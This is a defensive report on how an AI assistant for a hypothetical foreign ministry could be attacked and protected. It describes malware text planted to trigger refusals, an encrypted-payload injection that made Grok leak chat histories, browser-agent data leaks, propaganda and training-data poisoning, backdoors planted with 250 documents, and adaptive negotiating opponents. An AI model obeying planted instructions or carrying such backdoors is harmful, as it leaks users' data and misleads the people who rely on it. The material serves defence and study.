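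The Russia-aligned hacking group UAC-0099 has used planted text for a different purpose, to stop an AI from reading further. In August 2026 the Slovak security company ESET reported finding the technique in a script used against a target in Ukraine. The script installs malware, and the hackers had added a comment that plays no part in the code and asks for help making a nuclear weapon. ESET believes they wanted to trigger an AI's safety rules so that it would refuse to analyse the rest of the script. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, notes that UAC-0099 has previously passed targets to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. The reports do not state whether the trick worked.

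Similar text had appeared in June in a cluster of Python packages, according to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026). The security company Socket explained that such text can derail scanners that feed the start of a file to a model without isolating it as untrusted. ESET recommends backing up AI analysis with other methods, such as running a suspicious file in isolation and watching its behaviour.

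A foreign ministry could face the same problem in its documents. A hostile delegation might put alarming text in an annex to make an AI refuse to summarise it, and a genuine treaty on nuclear materials might cause a refusal by accident. Either way, the system should report the refusal and pass the document to a person, since a summary that silently omits an annex could be worse than no summary.

### Researchers' demonstrations

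Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) demonstrates how an ordinary request to summarise a web page could expose a user's conversation with Grok, xAI's chatbot. The security company published the demonstration in August 2026 but withheld the working attack text. The web page contains an encrypted block, the key to it and directions for decrypting it. A filter classifies text without running code, so it can only check the scrambled characters. Grok decrypts the block with its own code tool, and the attacker's instructions appear as that tool's output, which the model trusts more than text from a web page.

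Grok then opens a web address that carries the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and every prompt they wrote in the conversation. The user clicks nothing and sees no warning. Adversa AI reported the problem to xAI in June and could still reproduce the attack on 19 August.

The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* reports that the same leak fails against Google's Gemini chatbot because Gemini's code tool can't reach outside websites. Adversa AI got Gemini to produce content it normally refuses, though less often as the summer went on. So the model could be manipulated, but a restriction outside the model still protected the user's data. Adversa AI advises developers to record where each piece of text came from and to check any tool request that draws on fetched or decrypted material.

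Browsers with built-in agents create another route for attack. Ordinary browsers stop one website from reading another's data, but an agent that works across several open sites can carry data between them. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven such browsers in early 2026. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that in four of them, an instruction planted on one page could make the agent read data from another site. A diplomat who used one of these four to read a foreign newspaper while logged in to the ministry's webmail might expose the mailbox.

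Such findings are now frequent. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Their targets included the browser agent Claude for Chrome and an agent's stored memory. The teams chose their own targets and conditions, so their work is better evidence of what a capable attacker could do than of how often attackers do it.

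### Filters, marks and training

Filters are the easiest defence to add, but they suit diplomacy badly. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Filters may also flag genuine diplomatic text, such as a covering note that asks the reader to disregard all earlier versions of a draft.

Even a fairly accurate filter can flag more harmless messages than attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that Chancery receives 2,000 messages a month, two of which contain an attack, and that its filter catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless messages. Each month it would flag, on average, about 20 harmless messages and 1.8 attacks. Fewer than one in ten flagged messages would be a real attack, and the staff who check them would soon expect flagged messages to be harmless.

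Marking untrusted text takes little effort. The software might put Belmark's note between tags, with a standing instruction to treat everything between them as material rather than instructions. Microsoft's researchers found that marking makes injection harder, and David C says that even simple tags can help. But an attacker can imitate the closing tag so that the text after it appears to come from the ministry. The software should remove any imitation tags from incoming text.

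Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, with the operator's above the user's and both above anything that arrives through a tool. OpenAI trained a version of its small model GPT-5 Mini to do this, and its score on a test of conflicts between the operator's and the user's instructions rose from 0.84 to 0.95. OpenAI says such training also makes models more robust to prompt injection. The model's score on a measure of whether people would prefer its answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40, so the training seems to have made it slightly less pleasant to use. A foreign ministry should accept that trade, but only the developer can do this training, and Arden bought its model ready-made.

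### How CaMeL keeps untrusted text from choosing actions

A more reliable approach is to decide what the system will do before it reads anything untrusted. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published it in 2025, building on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends the design and explains how its parts fit together.

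Suppose a diplomat asks Chancery to compare the quota in Belmark's latest note with the one in its previous offer and to email the result to the head of Arden's delegation.

1. A planning model sees only the diplomat's request. It writes a short program: open the note, extract the quota, find the previous offer, compare the two and email the head of delegation.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a model, runs the program one line at a time and makes every tool call.
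3. When the program needs the quota, the interpreter gives the note to a quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns a value, such as 34,000 tonnes, and the interpreter stores it without showing it to the planning model.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value of where it came from and who may read it. These records are the "capabilities" in the name.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the records against the ministry's security policies. It would refuse to email Belmark anything that came from Arden's position papers.

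The white paragraph in Belmark's note now has little effect. Only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't search the library or open a web address. The paragraph can't change the program either, because the program is already written and the planning model never reads the note.

The capability records matter because separating the models doesn't stop every attack. If the diplomat had asked Chancery to send a document to the address given in the note, the plan would be legitimate, but an attacker could still change the address. The records mark the address as coming from an outsider, so the interpreter can apply a policy that forbids sending secrets there.

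In 2026 several research teams tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, which plants attacks in simulated office tasks such as banking, email and travel booking. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as substantially more secure than marking untrusted text, restricting the agent's tools or repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, with several models. Attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time in every combination of model and defence, compared with 34.7% to 50.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence.

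The loss of usefulness varied widely in those tests. When nobody was attacking, the defended systems completed between 26.3% and 66.7% of their tasks, depending on the model and the defence, while undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2%. Most of the models tested were small and cheap. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss will shrink as models become better at planning and writing code. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was also significantly slower than simple filters or marking, because the planning model has to write a whole program, whereas an ordinary agent just picks a tool.

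CaMeL is weaker when an attacker plants false data instead of orders. Belmark's note might show a quota of 34,000 tonnes to a human reader and 43,000 to the software. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks of this general kind, with these results:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| CaMeL's two models, without data tracking | 25.0% |
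| CaMeL with its normal data tracking and policies | 23.1% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking, which also follows indirect influences | 0% |

The strict setting covers cases where untrusted text affects a result without appearing in it, for example by determining which of two branches the program takes. The zero also depended on precise security policies, and according to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real work than for a test. Arden would need a rule for every kind of document and recipient, including awkward cases such as a document it shares with allies but not with Belmark.

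The design also assumes that someone can state the task in advance. It works well for "Extract the quota and compare it" but not for "Read this note and do whatever it requires", because the right steps then depend on the untrusted text. Much diplomatic work is of the second kind, so Arden would do best to use a CaMeL-style system for routine tasks that involve tools. For open-ended advice, it could use a model that reads everything but can write only to Arden's own diplomats. The advice could still be bad, because a quarantined model can misunderstand a note and a record of sources won't reveal the mistake.

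Two papers extended the design in 2026. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a way of writing rules about the order of events, such as "no payment before approval", so that software can check a plan against the rules before running it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* adapts CaMeL to groups of agents that pass messages to one another. If an attacker plants an instruction in a database, both the agent that reads the database and the agent that coordinates the work treat the instruction as untrusted. This would matter to Arden if Belmark's negotiator were also an AI.

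Simpler restrictions outside the model can also block many attacks. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes using seL4, a small and secure operating system core, to enforce an agent's permissions. On simulated banking and workplace chat tasks, this cut the attack success rate from 46–49% to 6–7%. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is old and easy to fool, so the improvement did not come from better judgement. The attacks that still succeeded may have needed only tools that the task itself required.

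David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, while Chancery is processing Belmark's note, it could open only files that Arden would be content to show Belmark. This is stricter than Meta's Rule of Two, and it would prevent the leak in the example without anyone having to judge whether the note was malicious. However, Chancery could not compare the note with Arden's priorities, so a diplomat would have to do that.

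### How often attacks succeed

The most capable models, known as frontier models, resist injection far better than older ones, although published rates vary with the test. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, the safety document released with the model. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises tests of Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview by the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI tested its own models against attacks hidden in material that an agent processes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the August results, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the October results.

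| Model (2026) | Test | Success of one attempt | Success after many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Restricted coding tasks | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 19 agent scenarios | 0.1% | Near zero after 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (August) | OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% | – |
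| GPT-6 Sol (October) | OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions | 2.87% | – |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't show which company's models are safest. Results also depend heavily on the task. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting and failed more than a sixth of the time in another, so a supplier's best figure may be a poor guide to how well a system that reads treaty drafts will resist attacks. OpenAI's models were much better at resisting users who openly tried to override their instructions than at resisting hidden instructions, with failure rates against such users of about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.01% for GPT-6 Sol. The higher failure rates for hidden instructions are the relevant ones for a ministry, because its opponents send documents rather than log in as users.

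The chance of a real breach also depends on who attacks, how often, and what other safeguards are in place, so none of these percentages measures it. Newer models are vulnerable too. In November 2026, *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reported successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in realistic business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio.

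### Why a low rate still matters

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, it has a 99% chance of failure. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, the same calculation gives about a 95% chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds. At 0.1%, the chance is about 10%, and the attacker would need roughly 1,000 attempts to reach 63%. Belmark could easily make a hundred attempts, because it sends drafts, annexes and letters throughout the talks and can plant several instructions in each.

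Real attempts are not independent. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt, so 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 98% of the time. The actual rate was only 78.6% by the 200th attempt, presumably because some situations were much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, an average of 1% could mean that an attack always works in one situation out of a hundred and never in the rest, where repeating it would gain nothing. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an adaptive attacker learns from each failure and reuses whatever works.

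Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice. David C recommends logging what the model reads, what it writes and which tools it asks for, because failed tool requests may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. Suppose Arden notices 5% of failed attempts and blocks the attacker as soon as it notices one. (The 5% is an illustration.) The attacker's chance of succeeding first is then:

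0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

Even quite poor detection would thus cut Belmark's chance from 63% to about 17%. But Belmark can avoid much of the risk of detection if it can buy or download the model that Arden uses, because it can then make its failed attempts in private and send Arden only the version that works.

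## Checking the system's sources and training data for planted material

Safeguards against prompt injection scan text for instructions. An opponent can also mislead Chancery with false information that contains no instructions. Suppose Belmark wants Arden to think that their shared cod stock is close to collapse, so that Arden might accept a smaller quota. Belmark could publish false catch figures on websites that Chancery will find when it searches. It could get the same figures into the training data for Arden's next model. Or it could keep half its trawlers in port for a month, so that accurate satellite pictures give a false impression.

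The first two methods are forms of data poisoning, which means planting material in a model's sources or training data to change what it says or does. The third relies on staged signals, like the decoys and misleading troop movements armies have long used.

The damage is easiest to repair in the first case, because Arden can block a false web page after finding it. Planted training material affects the model's weights, so its influence lasts until someone retrains or replaces the model, and the answers it distorts don't link to it. In the case of the idle trawlers, there is nothing to delete because every record of them is true.

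### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of poisoning by a state's supporters is the Pravda network, a group of websites that pose as news outlets and spread pro-Kremlin claims. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua. Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, traced its administration to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. By 2026 the network had nearly 300 sites, according to Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot and the fake Meloni quotes*.

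The network writes little of its own material. The Global Disinformation Index (2026) describes an analysis of 1,799 articles that the network's Estonian branch published over three months. The branch had repackaged Russian state media, military bloggers and anonymous Telegram posts as searchable pages with Estonian branding. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, believes the network's real audience is chatbots rather than people.

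In March 2025 NewsGuard published a test of this idea. It put 15 false claims spread by the network to ten chatbots, phrasing each as an innocent question, as a leading question and as a malicious user might. In 33% of the 450 responses the chatbot repeated the false claim, and in another 18% it declined to answer. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that 56 responses linked directly to false stories on Pravda sites. At least 95 responses must therefore have repeated a claim without linking to the network, so a ministry can't detect the problem just by searching for Pravda addresses in its system's citations.

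Later tests produced lower figures, but they used different questions and scoring.

| Test | False claims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 15 from the Pravda network | Ten chatbots repeated the claim in 33% of answers |
| May 2025 | Claims from the Pravda network | Ten chatbots repeated the claim or gave no answer 24% of the time |
| Early 2026 | Ten from Russian propaganda | Claude's free version repeated the claim 15% of the time when asked as a typical user might ask |
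| July 2026 | 15 from Russia, China and Iran | Six chatbots debunked the claim about three-quarters of the time |

The May figure comes from NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), which counts a refusal to answer as a failure. The March result would have been nearly 52% if scored that way. The chatbots may have improved a good deal in two months, or the May claims may have been easier.

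The July 2026 test is the newest and best documented. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers from NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral and a leading question about each claim, but no malicious one. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. NPR also found that the chatbots left a false claim wholly unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Replacing a chatbot with a search engine therefore wouldn't necessarily make a diplomat's research safer.

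### Deliberate flooding or gaps in the record

The March 2025 report argued that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with claims for them to absorb or find. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found little evidence for this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put 13 prompts to each of four chatbots, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, all on one day in April 2025. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four used the site to support the claim.

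Nearly all of those 34 citations came in reply to narrow prompts about details that mainstream news had not covered. In the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the citations to data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that poor ones dominate the search results. They reason that a network trying to exploit such gaps would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas this one translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the story.

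Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. These serious faults make the 33% a poor estimate of what ordinary users see. But the 5% comes from only 13 prompts, all in English, and they call their own work preliminary.

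The two sides disagree less than you would expect from the figures. In *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, also blames data voids. The remaining dispute is mostly about the network's intention, and a false page can fill a data void whether or not its publisher meant it to.

The lower figure offers foreign ministries little reassurance. Alyukov and colleagues point out that ordinary users rarely see this material, because it appears only when someone asks a highly specific question on a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards then fail. Diplomats ask such questions all the time. If Chancery looks up last year's cod landings at a small Belmark port, the web may hold three relevant pages, and Belmark could easily have written two of them.

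### The first day of a false story

Some gaps last only a few hours. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a man claiming to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, falsely accused him of misconduct. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reports that the real Zyon Lewis, whose name the video used, says he is not the man in it. More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Independent researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos.

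The next morning, NewsGuard found Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeating the accusation. AI Overview supported it by citing pages that did not mention the matter. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt attributes this to a data void, since nobody had yet published an authoritative rebuttal. She adds that Storm-1516 may not have been targeting chatbots.

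Diplomats often need answers in those early hours. On the morning of a negotiating session, Belmark, or someone who wanted the talks to fail, could release a forged video of Belmark's fisheries minister insulting Arden. If a diplomat asked Chancery about it, the system might find only copies of the forgery. Chancery should show when a claim first appeared and label it as unconfirmed until a second source supports it. This would sometimes delay true and urgent news, so Chancery should still show the report, with a label that prompts the diplomat to phone the embassy.

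### State media in training data

Planted web pages can also influence a model's training. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for Chinese state media. About 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, closely matched articles the state had scripted or curated. That was roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

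To measure the effect, the researchers further trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on state-scripted news. After only 6,400 articles, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. On the study's website, Waight and colleagues report results from commercial models that fit this finding. Nine people compared the models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons.

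The researchers acknowledge that each result has other possible explanations, and they believe the influence so far has been unintentional. A government that controls its press fills the web with its own version of events and removes the alternatives, and developers then collect whatever is there. But the experiment suggests a state could exert the same influence on purpose.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded state media's own websites would leave most of the copies in place. A ministry that tests its system only in English may miss the problem. NewsGuard found that leading chatbots spread pro-China false claims 33% of the time in Mandarin, compared with 24% in English.

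### Backdoors

A slant like this affects many answers, so a tester has a fair chance of noticing it. A backdoor is harder to find because it is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many documents an attacker would need to plant a backdoor. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

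1. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The larger models read proportionally more text.
2. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each began with part of an ordinary document, continued with the trigger, which was a fixed string of characters, and ended in random gibberish.
3. They gave the trained models ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared what the models wrote next.

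Models of every size tested wrote normally after training on 250 poisoned documents, but produced gibberish when the trigger appeared. The attack failed when only 100 poisoned documents were used. The researchers chose gibberish, a fairly harmless effect, because they could measure it during training.

Surprisingly, a model's size gave it no protection. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same 250 planted documents were enough, at only 0.00016% of its training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

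The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. They taught an 8-billion-weight version of Llama to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. This result matters for Arden because it fine-tuned its purchased model on records of old negotiations. A disloyal clerk who slipped false records into that set might not succeed, but a large number of genuine records would not reliably prevent the attack.

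None of this establishes that 250 web pages could make a model favour Belmark. Switching to gibberish is simple to learn, whereas a useful political backdoor would have to produce sensible-sounding advice that was slightly too generous and fitted whatever clause was under discussion. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted early would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

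The closest result to a political backdoor is from 2023, when Wan and colleagues used as few as 100 poisoned examples to make T5, an early language model, treat chosen words and phrases as negative. A country's name could be one of those phrases. But the attack required access to the examples used to teach the model to follow instructions, which are harder to reach than the public web.

### Staged signals

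In 1944 the Allies used dummy landing craft and false radio traffic to persuade Germany that the invasion of France would come at Calais. An AI that reads satellite pictures, ship-tracking data or intercepted messages can be deceived in the same way. Checking that a picture is authentic doesn't help, because it is a real picture of a scene the opponent staged.

A calculation can show how much a staged signal should change Arden's mind. Suppose Arden's analysts see a 10% chance that Belmark will send patrol boats into disputed water, and a satellite then photographs crews loading the boats. (The figures here are illustrations.) Belmark would load them 90% of the time if it planned to send them, and 10% of the time otherwise, for exercises. The chance that it plans to send them is then:

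(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

Now suppose Belmark likes to bluff, and loads its boats half the time when it has no plan to send them. The 10% for exercises becomes 50%, so the same photograph is much weaker evidence and the answer falls to about 17%. A system that learned from years of exercises without bluffs would still give 50%, and might advise Arden to make a concession or send boats of its own.

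The best remedy is a second signal that is hard for Belmark to fake, such as cancelled leave for the whole coastguard. If cancelled leave is nine times as likely when the plan is real as when it is not, it raises the probability of a real plan from 17% to about 64%. This holds only if the second signal is independent of the first. If Belmark staged the loading, it may also announce that leave is cancelled, which is easy to do, so Arden should look for evidence that crews have actually returned to work.

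Forgery costs less than staging, and chatbots are bad at spotting it. In 2025 NewsGuard showed three leading chatbots videos made with OpenAI's Sora, and the chatbots failed to identify them as AI-generated in 78% to 95% of tests. Another NewsGuard audit found that dedicated detection tools also make the opposite mistake, often declaring authentic images fake. A ministry should find out who filmed a video, and where and when, before it relies on a chatbot or a detection tool to judge it.

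### Choosing sources and tracing claims

The simplest check is a list of approved sources. Arden could let Chancery take factual claims only from Arden's fisheries institute, international scientific bodies and a few news agencies. Arden may have to pay for some of these sources. In 2024 NewsGuard found that 67% of top news sites asked AI chatbots not to access them, which can leave a system that relies on the free web with worse sources.

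A short list of sources has gaps. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR of cases in which the only existing rebuttal of a conspiracy theory was in Turkish. For Arden, the only rebuttal of a false claim might be in a local newspaper in Belmark. Chancery could search beyond the list but present anything it finds there as a lead that a person must confirm before it influences advice.

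Even material attributed to a respected source on the list needs checking. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Chancery's software should therefore fetch articles from the publisher's own site rather than accept copies or descriptions from elsewhere. Meta AI mentioned that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end, and a hurried diplomat might not read that far.

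Recording where claims come from makes such mistakes easier to find. For each factual claim in Chancery's advice, the software should keep the publisher, the date, the address and the passage that supports the claim. The passage is essential because a cited source may not support the claim. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis that found about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the sources cited. A diplomat who can see the passage beside the claim can check it in seconds.

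Arden should also keep a record of every file it uses for fine-tuning, including who supplied it and a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If a file later proves false, Arden can remove it, retrain the model and look for other files from the same person. Arden can't do this for the data used to train the model it purchased, so it depends on the model's supplier for that.

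Independent confirmation is the hardest check to do well, because copies of one story can look like separate sources that agree. One false story held that Human Rights Watch had reported 450 Ukrainians dying each month while trying to cross the Tisza River into Hungary. Ukrainian officials counted 70 deaths in illegal crossings of all the country's borders. Decode39 reports that 11 Pravda sites amplified the false story. A system that counted websites would count 11 confirmations, though the story had a single origin. Chancery should instead trace each report to its earliest known version and count the origins.

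Better still, confirmation should come from a different kind of evidence. Arden could check Belmark's catch figures against the results of its own research vessel, or against the price of cod at foreign ports. Caulfield finds that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually improves its answer, but this is a weaker check because the chatbot may still be working from the same false pages.

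### Test questions and the limits of sampling

A ministry can also ask its system a fixed set of questions at regular intervals and look for planted claims in the answers. The Institute of the Estonian Language has built a public test of this kind. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the institute put 75 questions in three languages to 60 models. The questions covered 14 propaganda narratives in neutral, biased and manipulative wording. Another AI model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and disinformation experts checked its scoring.

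A ministry can use public scores to choose a model, but it also needs to test its own system. NewsGuard found that Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, repeated falsehoods half the time when prompted with state-sponsored disinformation about the Iran war. The French armed forces ministry uses Mistral's technology but said that its tool was completely different and customised. If so, its tool could repeat falsehoods more or less often than Le Chat, and the ministry would have to run the same questions on it to find out.

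A simple calculation shows how many questions are enough for common problems. Suppose 5% of Chancery's answers repeat planted claims. (The 5% is an illustration.) Each randomly chosen answer has a 95% chance of being clean, so the chance of catching at least one bad answer is:

- with 20 questions, 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%
- with 100 questions, 1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every planted claim. If the reviewer misses half of them, the chances fall to about 40% and 92%. A clean sample also does not prove that the system is clean. If 3% of answers were bad, a 100-question sample would still contain no bad answers about one time in 20.

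The questions must also resemble the ones diplomats ask. A list based on famous false stories would test subjects with plenty of reliable sources and miss the obscure ones, where planted pages work best. Arden could sample questions from Chancery's logs, translate some into Belmark's language, and repeat the test whenever the model or its sources change.

This method fails against a backdoor with a rare trigger. If the trigger appeared in one question in a million, 100 random questions would have a 0.01% chance of including it, and Arden would need to ask about 3 million for a 95% chance. Worse, Belmark can choose a string that never occurs in ordinary work, so no sample of ordinary questions would contain it. Belmark can then include the string in a diplomatic note when it wants to activate the backdoor.

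Guessing the trigger is hopeless too. A string of ten random letters has about 141 trillion possible forms, and a near miss may give no warning. Souly and colleagues' models mostly behaved normally when given strings that looked similar to the trigger. A tester who found the right string might still not notice, because slightly generous advice is much less conspicuous than gibberish.

To make a trigger less likely to reach the model that gives advice, Arden could pass on only the tonnage and dates from Belmark's note, which also helps against prompt injection, or have a separate model reword the note. Either step would probably remove a trigger that is an exact string of characters, but a trigger based on meaning, such as a minister's name or a particular event, could survive the rewording. For the most important decisions, Arden could also compare the advice of two models from unrelated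 developers. A backdoor planted at one company would be unlikely to affect both models, but poisoned pages on the public web could end up in the training data of each.

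## Testing a negotiating system against an opponent that learns

Belmark's delegation could draw Chancery into a bad deal for Arden through bargaining alone, without hiding instructions or planting false pages. Like an adaptive attacker, it could try one argument after another and reuse whatever wins a concession. To test Chancery, Arden can build such an opponent and have it negotiate with a copy of the system before the real talks begin.

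### Why a fixed list of attacks is a weak test

Testers usually check an AI system's security by trying a list of attacks that worked on earlier systems and counting how many succeed. Running the list takes little effort and makes models easy to compare. But developers can train a model to resist the attacks on the list, and a real attacker whose first attempt fails will try something else.

Defences that do well on fixed tests can do far worse against attackers that adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar tricks. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*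 (2026) found that defences with some of the best scores on fixed tests let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks.

Lists are even less useful for bargaining, because a damaging message may contain nothing suspicious. A low offer with a tight deadline is normal diplomacy, and no filter should block it. A tester has to judge the attack by whether the system accepted a worse deal than it should have.

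### How to run the test

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, trained opponents in this way, using only the opponent's earnings as a guide. Arden could adapt their method as follows:

1. Define the payoffs. Arden might score each deal by the tonnes of cod it gains above its reservation value, and score no deal as zero.
2. Make an isolated copy of Chancery with invented limits that change between negotiations, so that the test records never contain the real figure of 30,000 tonnes.
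3. Measure how well an ordinary opponent does against the copy.
4. Let the opponent search for profitable tactics. A program writes several versions of the opponent's instructions, tries each in a few negotiations, keeps the versions that earn most and varies them again.
5. Measure the losses in fresh negotiations. The winning version owes some of its score to luck, so its results during the search are likely to be too high.
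6. Repair the weaknesses.
7. Train a new opponent against the repaired system and measure again.

Nobody has to decide which messages count as attacks, which saves work and avoids missing unfamiliar attacks. However, the choice of payoffs determines which weaknesses the search can find. An opponent that earns points only for cod has little incentive to discover Arden's limit beyond what helps it win cod. Arden could ask it to guess the limit after each negotiation and reward close guesses. Some enemies want the talks to fail, so a separate opponent should earn points when Chancery refuses a deal that Arden would have wanted.

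The records of a successful search are a manual for attacking Chancery. Arden should protect them as carefully as its negotiating papers.

### What the trained opponent won

In Wang and colleagues' simplest game, two sides have up to ten turns to agree on how to split 100 points. Each has a reservation value of 30, and its surplus is its share minus 30. The two surpluses therefore total 100 − 30 − 30 = 40 points in any deal, and an even split gives each side 20. If they fail to agree, both get zero.

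The opponent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 against all six target models. The search lasted five rounds. Each round kept the four best sets of instructions and wrote three variations on each, so the search tried at most about 60 versions. The researchers then tested the original and the trained opponent in 20 negotiations each.

| Target model | Opponent's average surplus before training | Opponent's average surplus after training | Target's average surplus against the trained opponent |
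|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65 | −25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

Before training, the opponent won about half the surplus from every model, so a tester might have concluded that all six were competent negotiators. After training, it persuaded GPT-OSS-120B to accept 5 points out of 100. That deal left the model 25 points below its reservation value, a worse result than the zero it would have got by refusing.

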